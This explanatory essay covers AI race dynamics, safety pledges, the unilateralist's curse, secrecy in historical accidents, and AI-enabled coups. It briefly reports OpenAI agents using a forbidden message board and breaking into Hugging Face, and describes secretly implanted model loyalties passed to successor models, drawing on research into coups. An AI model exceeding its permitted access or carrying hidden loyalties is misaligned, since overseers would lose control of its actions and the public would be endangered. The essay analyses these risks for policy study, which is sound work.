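Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, argues that developers and their AI systems also need to be competent at philosophy. For example, whether it is wrong to switch off an AI system may depend on what consciousness is. People might also ask a perfectly obedient AI what they ought to value and gradually adopt a bad answer. Dai says that in cryptography, colleagues kept finding flaws in schemes he had thought secure, which taught him not to be overconfident, but that philosophy has no such correction. People have only their own judgement to tell them whether an AI system has made progress on a philosophical question, and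 it may be easier for the system to impress them than to be right.

Dai therefore favours a pause of several decades. One reply is that extra time brings diminishing returns, so extending a pause from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from one decade to two. Dai answers that success requires solving several problems. In his example, each problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solved without a pause, and each decade halves the chance that it remains unsolved. For a single problem, the first decade raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points and the second by only 12.5. With four independent problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 6 to 32 per cent in the first decade and to 59 per cent in the second, so the second decade helps slightly more.

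The arithmetic is right, but it depends on all four problems being essential. If solving three of them would still lead to a fairly good future, the early years are worth more. Dai now also thinks that without a pause, good strategic advice from AI might be even more important than good philosophy.

A related proposal is that AI systems should become wiser before they do anything irreversible in a domain they do not know well. Wisdom here means a clear idea of what would count as a catastrophic mistake. For example, an AI system might bind itself to do whatever its wisest possible self would want, and define "wisest" using its current theory of how to weigh evidence. If it later rejects that theory, it may still be bound by the commitment.

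This is quasi-option value applied to ideas, and it is good advice for any decision that can wait. Judging when a system has become wise enough is harder. A developer cannot infer a system's philosophical assumptions from its good behaviour, and those assumptions would influence how the system trained its successors. If the assumptions were bad at the start, more reflection might only make the system more confident.

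### Skill also brings the danger closer

The points above concern who would best handle a given technology, but skilled people also make dangerous technologies arrive sooner. A less able team than Castle Bravo's would have made more mistakes, but it probably would not have had a 15-megaton bomb.

Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature can be put to both good and bad uses. To design a virus that delivers a gene therapy, biologists must learn how viruses can evade the immune system, and someone planning a pandemic would want the same knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, and as a result the model is very bad at producing them. But they also published the model and its training code. Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly restore the missing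 ability with further training, in which case the safety measure, though competent, protects people only from users who don't retrain the model.

Suppose a society develops one dangerous technology in a century, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If greater skill halves the risk from each technology but leads the society to develop three in the same century, the total risk rises to about 14 per cent. If it develops only two, the total is slightly below 10 per cent. The objection is therefore sound when skill speeds up discovery more than it improves safety.

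Skill can speed up defences too, such as vaccines and better monitoring of AI. Nielsen worries that societies usually adopt defences only as fast as their institutions can act, while discoveries can come much faster. Recruiting the most brilliant researchers therefore does not necessarily make a project safer. Reliability has less of this drawback, although a company with a clean record may win enough trust to deploy its systems more widely. Good judgement can lead a developer to stop, but this prevents the catastrophe only if less careful rivals also stop.

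## What do rivalry and the number of developers do to the risk?

A developer that stops to check its work may lose to a rival that carries on, so even a careful developer has a reason to skip checks. Apart from rivalry, the more developers there are who could take a harmful step, the more likely it is that one of them will mistake it for a good one.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

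Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The model looks for an equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's skill, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and it wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

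*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Enmity also adds danger because it raises the value of beating the others. A high *µ* makes the race safer because the outcome then depends mostly on differences in skill, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If *µ* is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on risk-taking, and teams take no precautions.

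With *µ* at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Doubling *µ* to 4 would reduce the 60 per cent in the second row to 20 per cent.

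The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. A team that knows only its own skill takes more risks the weaker it is. If every team's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on how far it is ahead of the runner-up. Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, meaning that each considers the other's success no better than a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level 0.3 below the leader's, and it would accept any level above zero. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the runner-up would have to drop to zero to catch up. The winning AI then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whereas both teams would have been completely safe if neither had known its own skill or the other's.

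A leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win, so the danger comes from learning that the race is close. Trager (2024) considers both possibilities in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In that model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. This exception applies to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which even the smallest lead wins. Whether openness between AI developers is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much the winner would gain from finishing a month ahead.

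Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

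*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, can wait until they know more. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up each period. It can use the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to bring a decisive advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

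Making the most powerful version safer can increase the overall risk of a disaster. In one example, enmity is fairly low, so that losing is only 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the total risk, because both states would start using this version before mastering the technology. Further improvements would reduce the total risk, which is low again once the technology is very safe.

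States that are bitter enemies may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case a safety improvement simply lowers the risk. In the model, reducing enmity never raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small safety advance until they have a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

This advice would be hard to follow, because researchers rarely know how close a rival is to changing its mind. It also hardly applies to AI systems that companies already use as fast as they can build them, since better safety techniques should reduce the risk from those systems. The concern is greater for a system that companies are holding back, because a method that made it look safe enough to release, while leaving a substantial chance of catastrophe, could do more harm than good.

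The two models also give different results for close races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most dangerous competitor can be a state that is somewhat behind and desperate to win. The paper compares it to a runner who could win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. If the state catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. The models differ because a team in *Racing to the Precipice* can gain ground only by giving up safety, whereas a state in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also wait and learn.

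In neither model can developers punish a rival for past recklessness, because the 2013 teams choose only once and the states in the later model respond only to present levels of knowledge. Developers also can't prove that they are being careful or sign an agreement that others could check. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that these omissions matter. In its model, a laggard can agree not to pursue one technology if the leader shares other discoveries, and both sides may have reason to keep the bargain. When the rewards of winning are high, though, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

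Both models count a disaster as a loss for every competitor but leave out the harm to people outside the race. A risk that all the competitors would accept could therefore be far too high for everyone else. The models also assume that competitors agree about how dangerous each choice is, but AI developers plainly disagree about this.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is dangerous even among people who want only to do good. Suppose a step is harmful, and each actor who could take it has an independent 5 per cent chance of judging it beneficial. With five such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. With 20 actors, it is 64 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the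 one who most overestimated the item's value.

They give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The figures of 23 and 64 per cent depend on the actors making independent mistakes. If all 20 rely on the same report, they will probably be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken step is closer to 5 per cent. AI companies share many methods and read the same research, so 20 companies are likely to be less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But they also have commercial reasons to proceed, so 5 per cent is probably too low an estimate of each company's chance of misjudgement.

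Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy, two of which are sharing information and allowing for the curse in one's own judgement. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. To allow for the curse, someone who finds that nobody else wants to go ahead should treat this as evidence that they are mistaken, and should demand a larger expected benefit when more people could act. In one of the paper's examples, a lone actor should proceed whenever it estimates a benefit above zero, but each of four actors should proceed only if its estimate is larger than the typical error in such estimates.

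If neither approach is enough, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. In the case above, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a mistaken step from 23 per cent, when any of the five actors can act alone, to about 0.1 per cent, because at least three would have to misjudge it. But it matters who votes, since a vote among those able to take the step would leave out everyone who had decided the technology was too dangerous to develop.

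Deference can also block good steps. Bostrom and colleagues themselves give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Suppose a step is beneficial but each of five actors independently has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising it. The step has a 92 per cent chance of happening if any of them can act alone, but a 32 per cent chance if a majority must agree.

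Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but say that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They add that scholars used to be too deferential, so unilateral action helped to correct this, whereas modern scientists win prizes for being first. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the point they concede about history its main argument.

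The objection is a strong defence of whistleblowers and unpopular research, but it is weaker for irreversible steps, because a later vote can reverse a mistaken ban but not a mistaken release. The case for deference is therefore strongest when the step is permanent and waiting does fairly little harm.

### The Manhattan Project as a race

The first atomic bomb is a good historical test of these ideas. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he decided to tell nobody. They write that he changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and that his confiding in colleagues triggered the British project. Other physicists had noticed the same thing, so someone else would probably have spoken up if he had not.

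Fear of a German bomb also drove the much larger American project, which Rotblat later joined. But Germany had never begun an industrial effort to build one, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found good evidence of this. Rotblat left around that time, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

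The race models explain the start of the Manhattan Project well. Trager notes that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Better information would have made this race less dangerous by showing the Allies that they were far ahead.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans still tested an atomic bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Japan was still fighting but was nowhere near having a bomb of its own. This fits both models badly, because in them the pressure to take risks comes from a rival, so it should have fallen when Germany dropped out. The project's leaders wanted to end the war, would have to justify the roughly $2 billion they had spent, and expected the bomb to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union.

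A defender of the theory can say, with some truth, that the Soviet Union became the new rival. But if governments can always find another rival, removing one will do little to end a race. The project had also gained its own momentum, a form of lock-in. Rotblat's departure made no difference because thousands of others stayed. A government that starts a dangerous project to beat a rival should therefore decide at the outset what it will do if the rival turns out not to be competing.

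### Competitive pressure on AI developers

AI companies have changed their testing and their promises since 2025, and some give competition as a reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described the tests as less thorough, and sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* called the change reckless. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because it compares two models and relies on anonymous accounts. Better tools can also make a shorter test more informative.

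The companies' written policies are firmer evidence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks measured a model's risk partly against competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would still be more protective than the other developer.

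This sounds reasonable for any single decision, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. But a company may overestimate a rival's model or fail to notice its safeguards, and small relaxations add up. If each of six companies accepted 10 per cent more risk than the one before, the last would accept 77 per cent more than the original level. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more people.

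Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). This is close to the reasoning of a team in *Racing to the Precipice*, except that Anthropic presented the change as a way to protect safety research.

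When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. That same week, the US defence secretary was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its limits on military use. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that it was unclear whether the threat and the policy were connected.

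Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards, and that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did less. They think admitting such limits is better than retaining a promise the company would not honour. It is more honest, but a company that has publicly promised to pause faces consequences if it carries on, and Anthropic no longer faces them.

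By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The leaders of the first three had said they would support a slowdown, but only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Competition can also raise standards, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's 2023 policy within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies almost always take more interest in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic, though he has an obvious incentive to say so. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *On Dario’s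 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by trying to lead on capability so that others will copy its safety practices, Anthropic encourages them to race on capability too.

Rivalry also doesn't explain every weakness in the companies' policies. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51 per cent, almost triple the median. Most companies could therefore do much more without taking on any burden that no competitor already bears. There is good evidence that competition has weakened promises about future models, but much less evidence that it has weakened the safeguards on current ones.

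### Protective technologies first

If developers can't all agree to stop, they may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For example, a government might pay for faster vaccine production before tools for designing viruses become widely available.

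Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and that each year between the two carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk over those five years is about 10 per cent. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years would have the same effect, but every developer would have to cooperate, whereas a single government or charity can pay for the defence.

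It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective, as in Nielsen's example of gene therapy. In AI, techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, which brings in money for the next, more powerful model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that rivals may respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. This applies most directly to techniques that make the dangerous technology itself safer to use. Vaccines and secure software might also embolden people, but they protect against harm whether it comes from a careful developer, a reckless one or a criminal. They are usually a better investment when nobody can control how rivals behave.

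Armstrong and colleagues suggest the related approach of steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gives little advantage. This would be equivalent to raising *µ* in their model. They admit that the technology itself largely determines how far this is possible.

In September 2026, Amodei applied similar reasoning to the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that China did not overtake the United States and its allies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. The extra time would help only if companies used it for safety work instead of preparing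 to speed up afterwards, so Amodei also proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check what it was doing.

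## Are open societies safer developers than closed ones?

Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies assumes that a developer's political system affects the danger. A closed society, where the government punishes criticism and voters cannot remove it, may have more accidents with a dangerous technology. Its government may also master the technology and use it to stay in power permanently.

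### Why rulers need critics

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that closed societies are bad at correcting mistakes. In a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he compared reformers who want to rebuild all of society from a blueprint with those who change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and adjust it after seeing the results. If a small reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can tell what caused it.

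Rebuilding a whole society at once requires a few people with a lot of power, and it disrupts so many lives that these people face constant complaints. To finish, they have to silence unreasonable objections, and Popper argued that they will inevitably silence reasonable ones too. As a result, even a benevolent dictator cannot find out whether his measures are working.

Popper argued that engineers can plan complicated machines as a whole only because they have already made all kinds of mistakes on a smaller scale. No manufacturer would start producing a new engine from a drawing without first building and adjusting a model. By that standard, anyone in any country who launches a superintelligence without a long record of similar systems is working from a blueprint.

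Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people get rid of bad rulers without violence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He did not assume that majorities are wise.

If his argument holds for technology, free reporting, courts and elections will expose a developer's mistakes earlier. Workers can report a fault, and victims can sue. The argument is much weaker for a mistake that nobody survives, so openness should help mainly by revealing the smaller failures that come first.

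Closed governments can experiment too. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* describes three Chinese scholars who in 1987 recommended piecemeal reform to their leaders but left out what Popper had said about closed societies. By then, China had tried market reforms in a few coastal zones before extending them. A one-party state can learn from such trials if the results don't embarrass anyone powerful.

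### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

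The immediate cause was probably an ordinary mistake. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and a supervisor had failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without the filter. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, an open society could easily have made the same mistake. A miscommunication similarly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet.

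Secrecy mattered more because it let the work continue. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it had to hide what the laboratory was doing, and no newspaper or outside inspector could object to its making anthrax in a city of more than a million people. Secrecy probably also made the accident deadlier. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if taken before symptoms appear, but a doctor who believed the story about meat had no reason to treat everyone who had been downwind.

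England also had a leak, in 1978. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, caught smallpox in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died that September. Openness had not prevented the leak, but health officials quickly identified the virus and vaccinated hundreds of people, and only Parker's mother caught it from her. By the mid-1980s, after a government inquiry and pressure from the World Health Organization, only two laboratories in the world officially still held the virus.

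Secrecy contributed more directly to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. During a test, the reactor fell to a power level at which it was unstable. According to *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the operators should have shut the reactor down immediately, but they withdrew control rods to raise the power and continued the test. When they finally pressed the emergency button to stop the reaction, the rods' graphite tips briefly sped it up.

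Soviet specialists had reason to worry about the Chernobyl reactor's design before the accident. A similar reactor near Leningrad had a serious accident in 1975, which the authorities kept secret. Tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the problem with the control rods, but the operators at Chernobyl had no clear warning of how dangerous it was. International experts at first mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they put much more of the blame on the design and on the failure to pass on such lessons.

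Secrecy also made the response worse. The authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearest town, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children drank contaminated milk, which caused many of the thousands of thyroid cancers that followed.

An American company had also failed to pass on a warning. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at a power station in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling water too soon. An engineer at the company, which had designed both reactors, wrote a memo about the danger. The memo was not classified, but it got lost in the company's bureaucracy and never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

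The two countries differed more in how they responded. A presidential commission published the story of the memo within seven months of the American accident, and by the end of 1979 the industry had set up an institute to share such reports among power stations. Eleven years after the accident near Leningrad, Soviet operators still didn't know enough about it. This supports Popper's claim that open societies learn faster, but it gives little reason to think they make fewer mistakes the first time.

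### Secrecy inside democracies

Democracies can also hide a project from their voters. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and they were told very little. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in war spending, but he agreed to leave one mysterious plant alone at the secretary of war's request. He learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the United States used it on Hiroshima.

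The Manhattan Project had a good reason for secrecy, since publicity could have helped a German bomb project. But the secrecy also prevented Congress from asking whether the work should continue once investigators had found that Germany had no bomb project. Popper's argument applies to the Manhattan Project almost as well as to a dictatorship, because the people running it heard few outside critics.

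Civil nuclear power was less secret, but democracies were still slow to give it independent regulators. In *Breaking the iron triangle around nuclear safety regulation*, a study of France, Japan and India, Andrews-Speed and Putra (2024) write that groups with an interest in promoting nuclear power dominated the industry in the early years of national programmes. Japan created a more independent regulator only after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011.

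Even a free press cannot make people act on its warnings. Starting in 1982, the Indian journalist Rajkumar Keswani published warnings about a pesticide factory in Bhopal. In December 1984, gas from the factory killed thousands of people.

An AI company in a democracy can be nearly as closed as a wartime weapons project. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board, but the public didn't learn of this until after the agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. For safety, how much outsiders can see of a project may matter more than whether its country is a democracy.

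### Comparing accident records

A few famous disasters cannot show which political system is safer, and the broader statistics are also unhelpful. The most relevant study is Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?* It compares each of 224 countries with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed features such as area and mountains. For each country and year, it records whether any disaster occurred, counting events that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help.

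They measured political freedom with a score for "voice and accountability", which reflects free media and people's ability to choose their government. Across 2,621 country-years from 1996 to 2016, they found no statistically significant link between this score and technological disasters, which include industrial and transport accidents. Contrary to Popper's argument, a one-point rise on the roughly five-point scale was associated with about 50 per cent higher odds of a disaster, although this could easily be due to chance.

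The results for floods and storms suggest a reason to distrust that estimate. A one-point rise in freedom went with odds about 2.4 times as high, and this result was statistically significant. Freer countries might prepare badly for these events, but it is more likely that their journalists and officials report more of the damage. The study's maps show a low disaster risk for Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Syria and a high one for Switzerland and New Zealand. The direction of the effect surprised Tselios and Tompkins, who suspected that their governance data were poor.

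Missing reports can reverse a comparison between open and closed countries. Suppose an open country has 10 serious accidents and a similar closed country has 15, but a database records 95 per cent of the open country's accidents and only 60 per cent of the closed country's. The database would then show an average of 9.5 accidents for the open country and 9 for the closed one, so the closed country would look slightly safer despite having 50 per cent more accidents. The gaps in reporting can be enormous. When the Banqiao dam and others near it collapsed in China in 1975, tens of thousands of people died, and the government kept the toll secret for years.

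The method also limits what the study can show. It compares each country with itself over time, and political freedom usually changes slowly, so there are few large changes to learn from. It counts a year with one bus crash that killed ten people the same as a year with a disaster like Chernobyl.

Corruption may matter more than the form of government. In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) found more technological disasters where public officials were more corrupt, based on data from 98 countries. An official who takes a bribe may license an unqualified pilot, or spend money on a new building when an old one needs repair. But Yamamura accounted for democracy with a separate adjustment for each country, so his results don't show whether democracy makes a difference. The link with corruption is also uncertain, because Tselios and Tompkins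 found no significant link between corruption and technological disasters.

Wealth and economic policy also complicate the comparison. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, which examines 105 major industrial disasters, concludes that workers face far greater hazards in industrialising countries than in developed ones. Many closed societies are poor, so poverty may account for harm that seems to come from dictatorship. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, a study of 127 countries, links business-friendly reforms to more disasters, and democracies can adopt such reforms as readily as closed societies can.

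The available comparisons of laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens cover rules and institutions, not accidents. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) reports that the number of such laboratories, including planned ones, grew from 59 to 69 in two years. Only seven of the 27 countries assessed got a good overall score for managing the risks, according to Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven as having "good" biosafety management*. Most of the planned laboratories were in countries with relatively low scores for governance and stability. That is concerning, but a country with excellent rules can still have a leak, as the Birmingham case shows.

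The statistics therefore do not show whether closed societies have more accidents. The case studies are better evidence because they show how secrecy kept warnings from people who needed them, but there are too few of them to estimate how large the difference is.

### Rulers who cannot be removed

A closed society could have an excellent safety record and still be the wrong developer. If it built AGI without an accident, its rulers might use the system to keep power permanently. Their competence would then make the outcome worse, so accident statistics can't settle whether it matters who builds AGI first.

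The economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) examines the danger of permanent dictatorship. Totalitarian governments try to control almost every part of life. Caplan argues that the worst of them did not last in large part because of succession. After Stalin and Mao died, new leaders relaxed their policies. Freer countries also showed people under totalitarian rule that life could be better, and helped defeat Nazi Germany.

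Technology could remove obstacles to lasting dictatorship. Surveillance could identify disloyal officials before they reached the top, and medicine could keep a dictator alive much longer. A world government would leave no freer country to learn from or flee to. North Korea has kept its system through two changes of leader, which suggests that some dictatorships can already survive succession.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if they merged into one. He admitted that these figures involved guesswork, but they show how much his argument depends on some places remaining outside the dictator's control. *AGI and Lock-in* describes AI systems that enforce a regime's founding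 instructions, which would add another way to solve the problem of succession.

Democracies could end up in the same position. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought point out that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders and soldiers were reluctant to carry out his orders, and parliament voted to end it within hours. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection, unless their developers had trained them to refuse such orders.

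Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, each of whom independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is about 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number needed to three, the chance rises to about 51 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but needing fewer people still makes a coup much easier.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to them alone. Someone inside a company could secretly build a loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to later models when it helps train them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the takeover and attack rivals' computers.

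The paper recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest ones. These are mostly ordinary democratic safeguards, and officials and voters would have to apply them before the systems were powerful enough to operate without their cooperation.

### The case for a democratic lead

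Many people who fear permanent dictatorship want democracies to reach powerful AI first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while limiting its rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He hoped its rivals would eventually see that they could gain more by joining than by competing.

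Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, so a dictatorship that got it first might never lose power. He wanted American companies to protect their secrets much better, and expected the US government to take charge of the work. He also thought a comfortable lead would help with safety, because the leader could spend some months of it on alignment without being overtaken.

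The race models support this last point, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But the models treat the size of the lead as given, whereas the democracies would have to race to obtain it. China could reasonably see a plan for military superiority as a threat and respond by working faster or stealing more. The lead would then shrink while both sides took greater risks.

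A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without a race, a democracy and a dictatorship are equally likely to finish first, and whoever wins has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing raises the democracy's chance of finishing first to 80 per cent, but also raises the chance of catastrophe to 20 per cent. Let a safe democratic victory be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a safe victory for the dictatorship *v*. Racing is better if

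0.64 + 0.16*v* > 0.45 + 0.45*v*,

which means that *v* must be below about 0.66. If racing raised the democracy's chance only to 60 per cent, *v* would have to be below about 0.23. Someone who thinks a dictatorship's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction should therefore accept a good deal of extra danger to prevent it. Someone who expects it to be bad but bearable, or thinks China would simply keep pace, should not.

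The calculation also depends on the winner remaining a democracy. Aschenbrenner's plan requires strict secrecy, which would keep out journalists and most of Congress as well as spies. Bostrom says it is far from certain that a nationalised project would stay under effective democratic control, and notes that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter, which shows how quickly an elected government can already act on AI without public debate.

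In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei supports democracies leading in AI but accepts that they could turn it against their own people. He wants them to use it for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. This limit is sensible, but someone has to enforce it. If the lead is meant to protect democracy, legislators and courts need enough access to AI projects to notice when the lead no longer does that.

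### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Free institutions might be unable to cope with some technologies even if no dictatorship existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one by luck, since they cannot un-invent a technology.

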